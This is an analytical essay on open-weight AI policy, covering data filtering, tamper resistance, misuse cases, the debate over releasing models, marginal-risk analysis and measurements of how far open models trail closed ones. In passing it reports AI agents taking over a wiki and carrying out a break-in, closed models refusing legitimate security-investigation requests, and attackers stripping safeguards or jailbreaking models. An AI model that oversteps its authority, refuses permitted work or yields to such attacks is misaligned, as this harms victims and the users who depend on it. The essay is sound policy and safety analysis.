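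Removing individual tokens from training data suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject more than removing whole documents does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little the filtered models know about medicine, not how hard it would be to teach them. The paper also reports that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile retraining as a leading method of making a trained model forget.

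Even a well-filtered model can use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models short passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats, and the models did well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, stopped them from using the passages. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. This weakness matters less than it sounds, because a search tool that can find such passages would also help a person without any AI, though an expert model may be better at choosing what to search for.

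Filtering is least promising against hacking, where open-weight models are so close behind the frontier. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them. A model that has never read about security flaws will be bad at fixing them. Filtering also seems to have little effect on simple tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it probably won't help much against loss of control.

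### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can instead try to make a safeguard hard to remove after training, but this has worked poorly so far. Inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

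Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by starting earlier. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 steps of ordinary training. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical writing to bring a model of about one billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little loss of general ability.

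Two million tokens is still only about 20 novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Every defence Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. They also used medicine as their stand-in, and the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than theirs. If the advantage keeps growing with model size, the method could become a serious barrier, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

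### Testing for the worst user

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so they should at least test beforehand how dangerous other people could make it. This means removing the model's refusals, retraining it on harmful tasks, and giving it search tools, as a hostile user would, before measuring how dangerous it is. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported retraining it this way before release.

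The tools for such tests are improving. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for evaluating the dangers that an open-weight model's safeguards hide. *TamperBench* (2026), the first common benchmark for resistance to tampering, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. Before that, researchers had each chosen their own attacks and measures, which made defences hard to compare. Most of this work still concentrates on retraining. Attackers can also merge two models or cut parts out of one, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods.

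Developers also need time to act on what they find. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks is a short delay, but it is a step in the right direction. Özcan and colleagues want to make staging routine through tiered release, along with public investment in preparedness. A period of hosted access would let a developer see how people try to misuse a model while it can still decide to withhold the weights.

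A test result means little unless developers specify which attacker it concerns. Needing $50 of computing and a $200,000 dataset would not stop a state laboratory, but it may well stop an amateur working alone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing, much as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. They would describe each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. There is no evidence so far that developers who do this make better decisions.

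Attacker profiles could mislead developers who consider each attacker separately. Once one skilled person has restored a dangerous ability to a model, they can upload the altered version for unskilled people to use for free. The thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show that people share this kind of work. An open-weight safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish the result, a much higher standard than withstanding the typical criminal.

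Zhang also cites machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a problem for any developer, but a bigger one for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once they have released it.

### Who has misused what

Criminals are already using open-weight models to do harm. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. The offenders did not need the best model in the world, only one that was good enough and that nobody could stop them from altering. Researchers have also found open-weight models retrained specifically for malicious tasks.

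The best-known cases of AI use in terrorism and espionage involve closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages, and Semafor, citing The New York Times, describes that AI as "mostly closed". In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Safeguards on closed models do fail. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch these jailbreaks once they know about them.

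Critics can fairly object that, outside image abuse, most of the serious misuse on record may have happened through closed-model services, which are supposed to be safer. That would be unsurprising, because closed models have been the best ones, and a militant with a phone can open a chatbot much more easily than run GLM-5.2 on a rented server.

The usual reply is that misuse of open-weight models goes unseen. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) notes that people can run these models without relying on a commercial provider. There may therefore be no company with a record of what they asked. Anthropic could expose the spying campaign because the hackers were using its service. The public record of attacks could then be badly skewed, as with the counts of misbehaving models. Suppose equal numbers of attacks used closed and open-weight models. If the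 public learned which model was involved in 20% of the closed-model attacks but only 2% of the open-weight ones, the record would show ten times as many attacks using closed models.

Those percentages are invented, and the reply is a little too convenient, because it could be used to defend any number of hidden attacks. We can partly check it against the image cases. Open-weight models dominate those cases, and investigators can find abuse images in circulation without a provider's help. Closed models dominate the cases of attack planning, where the evidence is mainly in the user's conversations with the model. We would expect this pattern if providers' records affected which cases were counted.

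We would also expect this if offenders simply pick the best tool that will do what they want. Open-weight image models have been good enough for abusers for some time, while open-weight language models were until recently clearly worse than closed ones at hacking and planning. Better forensics would help separate the two explanations. Researchers can already tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was derived from, so police who seize a suspect's computer could learn what was running on it. Victims who see only the attack usually could not tell which model was used.

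The second explanation is also worrying. If criminals go wherever the tools are good enough, hackers would start to move to open-weight models as those models catch up. In June 2026, according to Axios, Graphistry evaluated GLM-5.2 for security work and called it the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience. Records from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what criminals will use in 2027.

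## The case for keeping open models close to the frontier

Ngo wanted open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, and most arguments so far have treated that lag as useful time. Some people think the lag is itself harmful, because it is dangerous for only a few companies to have strong models, even if no criminal ever gets hold of one. They want open models to catch up, so they could accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation.

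### Power over the strongest models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to regulate frontier developers. He compared a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, which nobody can build to do only good. He argued that a regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up limiting the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. They can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one faster.

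Howard argued that if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get full access to it by training a model, stealing one or joining a company that has one. He feared that the few groups who succeeded could become more powerful than any state. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, such as connecting it to sensitive infrastructure, but not its development.

Parts of the essay have aged badly. Howard thought that about $100 million would buy a place among the leaders, which thousands of companies could afford. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* now puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. That makes concentration worse than Howard expected, but it also makes training easier to control than he claimed. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do no harm until somebody uses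 them. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Howard could count testing as use, but then his rules on use would have to apply inside the companies.

Better evidence for his worry came in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their work were cut off mid-task. International access to the more widely used of the two returned only on July 1.

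Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way. That permanence makes open-weight models good insurance, though it also makes a faulty release hard to repair. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges for countries without a frontier developer. But a company that loses access to the best model for three weeks can probably manage with one from six months ago. Many other benefits of open models don't require a frontier model either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with speech models for te reo Māori and a tool that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal.

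Political power is harder to spread with second-best models. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. If the best model is much better than the rest, people who dislike such decisions have no comparable model to switch to.

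Supporters of open models therefore face an awkward choice, as the academics Asawa and Gonzalez explain in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. Open models at the frontier would spread power, but nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on them. Weaker open models would avoid that problem but leave power concentrated. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions that can work on frontier models without necessarily publishing the weights. Konwinski similarly proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, though he admits it would not match the largest companies' budgets.

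### Brooks's objection to precaution

Ben Brooks thinks the bigger mistake is to hold open models back before anyone has shown they are too dangerous. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an unspoken consensus that companies may openly release models with older capabilities but should keep those with the newest closed. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

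Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and alter than closed ones, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw them. But he wants governments to permit them by default and to restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not deal with it. Banks can block criminal payments, for example, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Without open models at the frontier, he predicts "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies would have to rent every capable AI system from a few firms and could not examine these systems properly, adapt them freely or be sure their data stayed private. When he wrote, developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

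His case also rested on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That was debatable in August 2025 and is now wrong for hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Brooks's rule could therefore justify restrictions on some models today, if less burdensome measures fail.

The rule has a more basic problem, because the most convincing evidence that an open-weight model is harmful would arrive after its release, when a restriction can no longer recall it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concluded from this that developers should assess such models more thoroughly before release. Brooks partly agrees and, if necessary, would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and write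 down their reasons for releasing the model.

### Who signed the 2026 letter

In July 2026, much of the industry made some of the same arguments as Brooks in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Some US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese models at the time. Alexander cited this letter as a reason not to campaign against open-weight AI.

News reports disagree about who signed because companies kept joining. The launch-day version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. That list explains The Next Web's headline, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, which was soon out of date. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*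 (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not among them. Neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, although their models were a large part of the debate in Washington. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a separate letter of July 28 that calls on the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed it.

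The open-weights letter argues that downloadable models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It admits "real and distinct risks" but calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure". It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and opposes "premature restrictions" on open models.

The letter falls short of what Brooks wants. No signatory promises to publish its best model, and the letter recommends cheap, specialised models for most work. OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their strongest models closed. Many signatories also stand to gain from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells access to closed models.

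Anthropic published Amodei's reply on July 27. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He pointed out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

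- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agreed with the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

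Amodei and Brooks are closer than their reputations suggest, since both would accept testing before release. They would probably disagree about a model whose test results were unclear. Brooks would allow its release by default, while Amodei doesn't specify in his statement what should happen.

### Finding faults from outside

On safeguards, the letter argues that outsiders can find and fix faults only in models they can inspect, and that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this some support, since the company knew for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki before outside researchers revealed the takeover. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Some safety research also depends on published weights. For TamperBench, researchers could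 attack 21 models in many ways because they could download and retrain them.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can read source code, spot an error and release a fix for everyone to install. Nobody can find a fault by reading a model's billions of numbers, so researchers have to test how the model behaves or probe its internals with special tools. A corrected model also doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded and altered.

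Inspecting a model doesn't require publishing its weights either. UK AISI tests closed models with the developers' filters switched off. Asawa and Gonzalez object that the companies still decide who gets this access, what they may study and when it ends. Their objection is a good argument for giving independent researchers secure access on terms the companies don't set. Researchers would learn more about the most capable models that way than by studying weaker open ones.

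### Marginal risk, step by step

Supporters of an open release often argue that it adds little to what criminals can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. The steps might go as follows for a new open-weight model that could help ransomware gangs attack hospitals.

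1. Specify the threat. Here, a gang with ordinary skills breaks into a hospital's network and demands money.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already sell one another malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen access keys, as Axios reported in June 2026.
3. Examine existing defences, such as backups and software updates.
4. Look for evidence of what the release would add, perhaps by comparing how far testers get with the model and without it.
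5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. People disagreed about this risk partly because they had studied different steps of the analysis under different assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that marginal-risk analysis doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. More than two years after Kapoor and colleagues' study, most evaluations still did not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

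How dangerous the release of a new open-weight model looks can depend almost entirely on the baseline. Suppose ransomware would do 100 units of harm to hospitals a year in a world without open-weight models. Existing ones raise this to 180, and a new one would raise it to 185. The release looks safe compared with existing open models, because it adds only 5 units. But if the older models had never come out, the new one alone might have raised the harm from 100 to about 184, and the same release would look reckless because it added 84 units.

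Both figures are right, but they suit different decisions. The developer of the new model can fairly say that withholding it would prevent only 5 units of harm. A government deciding whether to allow such models at all should look at the whole rise from 100.

Small steps can also add up. Imagine a rule that permits any release that raises the current level of harm by no more than 5%. If every release uses the full allowance, the harm after n releases is

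R(n) = R(0) × 1.05ⁿ.

After 15 releases it has doubled, and after 30 it is more than four times the original level, though every developer has obeyed the rule. A regulator could prevent this by measuring from a fixed date and capping the total rise at, say, 20%. The fourth release would then break the cap. Its developer could rightly complain that it added about as much as each of the first three, but the regulator has to refuse someone to keep the total within the limit.

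A fair test of what an open model adds compares it with closed models as a criminal could actually use them, including with any jailbreaks that work. On ability alone, GLM-5.2 would seem to have added little to Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus refused SaferAI's hacking tasks and GLM-5.2 did not.

The marginal-risk argument both helps and hurts Brooks's case. Open models that copy what people can already download add little risk, but an open-weight model at the frontier has no open predecessor of similar ability, so its marginal risk could be large. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore reserves the strictest testing, along with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open-weight releases that surpass the closed frontier.

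### Do equal models favour the defender?

Releasing an open model could still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face has become the usual example. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to investigate the July break-in with leading closed models. Investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, but the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days, and no stolen passwords or keys had to leave its systems. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies first spoke.

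Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers ignore guardrails and "defenders need the same capabilities". The incident doesn't quite support that, because an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack and a weaker model was good enough to investigate it. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that wouldn't refuse its requests. The company says its experience is no argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises others to have their own model ready before an attack.

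Delangue also claims that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. Delangue could be right about some defenders and Papadatos about others.

Suppose that attackers and defenders learn of a software flaw on the same day. Attackers need a days to build an attack, the software's maker needs p days to write a repair, and its customers need d days to install it. Customers are then exposed for

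max(0, p + d − a) days.

Suppose a is 60 and p is 20 without AI. A strong model makes either job ten times faster, but it doesn't speed up installation, which takes a cloud company one day and a hospital 30 days.

| Who has the strong model | Cloud company exposed | Hospital exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 days | 0 days |
| Attackers only | 15 days | 44 days |
| Both sides | 0 days | 26 days |
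| Defenders only | 0 days | 0 days |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Howard and Delangue have in mind the case where attackers will have the model anyway. Giving it to defenders then helps everyone, though only the cloud company becomes completely safe. If attackers would not otherwise have the model, an open release leaves the cloud company safe but exposes the hospital for 26 days. The defence argument is therefore strongest when the attackers are states or skilled criminals, who can steal a model or get round a closed one's safeguards, and weakest when they are people who could do little without the download.

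Real hospitals may be worse off than the one in the table. Woodward and Rogoyski describe "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and cannot absorb AI defences. They say AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. A hospital with those problems needs staff and money more than it needs a better model.

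But hospitals don't have to do all the work themselves. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Installing a fix like that can protect organisations that have never heard of the flaw, and Google did not have to publish a frontier model to make the fix possible.

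Giving strong models only to defenders produces the best result in the table, and governments and companies have tried it. After the June order, the US government let certain trusted partners use the more specialised of Anthropic's two models. But choosing the partners is difficult, and a small firm, or a hospital in a country without a frontier developer, is unlikely to be chosen.

Equal access is much harder to defend in biology. Amodei fears that capable models may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. If making and distributing a vaccine takes 700 days, defenders with the same model as the attackers would still be exposed for nearly two years, even if they finished the research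 on the first day.

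## How far open-weight models trail in general ability

People who disagree about open models often have different lags in mind. In 2024, Ngo thought open models trailed by a year or two, and in August 2026, Alexander put the lag at about six months. Measurements made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. The researchers used different tests and different definitions of catching up.

### How to measure a lag

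An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus that of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed and the model hadn't changed.

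Let S(t) be the best open-weight score on date t, and C(S) the date on which a closed model first reached the score S. The lag on date t is then

lag(t) = t − C(S(t)).

Between open-weight releases S(t) stays the same, so the lag grows by one day every day. When a better open-weight model comes out, S(t) jumps to a score that closed models reached more recently, and the lag falls. New closed models don't change the lag. By December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi would have been 93 days behind even if Fable 5.2 had never come out.

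An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day of its release, and people usually quote that figure. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 120 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 to 184 days before each new release and average 124 days, almost twice the release-day figure.

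The release-day lag can also be much shorter than L(T), the time between closed and open-weight models crossing a fixed threshold T. Suppose closed models reach a score of 100 in January, 110 in April and 120 in July, and the best open-weight score jumps from 95 to 120 in September. The release-day lag is two months, but L(T) is five months if the danger threshold is 110 and eight months if it is 100.

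### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has published two widely used estimates of the gap. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the 90% confidence interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

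Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on a single scale. Researchers need such a scale because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, most tests become too easy within months or years, so models from different years have often taken different ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, deals with this by borrowing a method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

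p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of getting it right. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

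CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, a model about eight months older. Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release and rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the GitHub user yaroslavvb calculated much shorter lags for the same two models from another Artificial Analysis index.

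| Open-weight model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

In 2026, another group of researchers compared open and closed models on 17 tests. For each test, they set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each level. This measures L(T) almost directly. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private tests, whose questions the testers try to keep secret.

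According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the institute ran a test in September on a less familiar subject, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months, a gap between those found in the other tests.

### Public and private tests

The questions in a public test can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train a model on tasks very similar to those in the test. Both raise the score more than they raise the ability the test is supposed to measure.

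Closed developers can focus on benchmarks too, but open-weight developers may do it more. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) assumes that the leading Chinese open developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American closed ones, because they want people to see them as close behind. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this, and calls their models "genuinely strong".

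Z.ai said that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the claim with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
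| SWE-Bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The mathematics test is now so easy for all three models that it hardly distinguishes them. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below the model that Z.ai said it nearly matched, and well below the older Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

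One private test, PortBench, isn't enough to establish how good GLM-5.2 is at programming. Z.ai could fairly object that its claim was about standard coding tests and models using similar amounts of computation, and that rewriting command-line programs is only a small part of programming. Oddly, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 also got almost the same score on PortBench, although Opus 4.8 did clearly better on SWE-Bench Verified.

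But CAISI saw the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as closed models two months old. On CAISI's tests, which the centre had committed to before seeing any results, it looked eight months behind. As Willison noted, DeepSeek's own technical report put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, a wider gap than the tests it reported suggested.

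Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through another hosting company, and a badly configured host can make the model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running both models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Some private tests may also favour closed models. For example, OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

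The gap in everyday work is harder to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. Lambert finds that open models handle long tasks less well, so users have to start over more often. Closed models can disappoint in the same way. Lambert's main example of a model with superb scores that few people used for such work is Google's Gemini 3.

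For the first half of 2026, a lag of six to eight months is more believable than a lag of two to four months. CAISI chose its tests in advance, ran every model under similar conditions and had no model of its own to sell, and results from the other private tests also suggest the longer lag. Raschka's estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 64 days comes from an index much like the one that put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, so the true lag is probably longer.

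### Ties, points and dates

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so in May it repeatedly resampled its test results and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open-weight model that is probably a little worse can count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

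The 5% rule makes sense for checking whether a closed model is demonstrably better, but the stricter rule is better for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare. That government needs the most likely date on which open models catch up.

Epoch also measured the gap in points, and found that the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take

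8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

This is much closer to the six months that the stricter rule gives than to the four months in Epoch's headline.

According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, an 8-point gap corresponds to a time horizon about three times as long (2^(8/5)). For example, if an open-weight model could complete a two-hour task half the time, the closed model could complete a task of about six hours half the time.

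A gap in points and a gap in months can move in opposite directions. If the frontier started to rise by 28 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal only about three and a half months, though the open model would be no closer in ability. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the gap in ability, while the gap in months matters more for a hospital replacing its old computers.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of release date. Some developers offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Raschka uses the date the weights became public, which is the right one for assessing misuse because the developer controls access until then.

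For closed models, the gap between the announcement and release dates can be much larger. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores just above o3 in Epoch's data. It came out nine months after o3's release but 13 months after the announcement.

### From GPT-4 to Kimi

Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year and that no later model had led for even a third as long. The open-weight DeepSeek-V2 caught up after about 14 months, but only because Epoch counted its score of 125 as a tie with GPT-4's 126. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models also took over a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems. Ngo's "year or two" was a fair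 description of that period.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, closed the gap on Epoch's index by matching the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Closed developers moved well ahead again in September, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, o1-mini and the larger o1-preview.

DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open reasoning model, in January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. The study of 17 tests found that the gap was narrowest around then and had grown since. Other measurements put the narrowest point at a different time. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the gap was narrowest when DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026. It was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, only weeks before R1. But yaroslavvb warns that this index relies on today's hard tests, on which older models score too low to be ranked reliably.

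R1 matched o1 less closely than its reputation suggests. On WeirdML, no open model had reached o1's level 11 months after o1-preview came out, including R1 and its improved version of May 2025. But Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested the models on a different set of problems and found that the improved R1 closed the gap after eight and a half months.

They think the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new way to make models more capable and narrowing as other developers work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and claim that open models have caught up in half the time in each new era than in the one before. In the current era, that of models that carry out long tasks on their own, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

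The cycles are convincing, but the halving is less so because it relies on three eras and on which closed model is chosen to start each one. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure, the catch-up time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to six. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead over China may even be growing. Open models clearly catch up faster than they did with GPT-4, but the measurements since 2025 vary too much to show whether the catch-up time is still falling.

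If the cycles continue, the average lag will be a poor predictor of when open models gain the abilities that matter most. A dangerous ability that comes from a new training method would appear at the start of a cycle, when closed models have just pulled ahead. One that comes from gradual improvement in familiar skills such as programming could reach open models sooner.

### Fully open-source models

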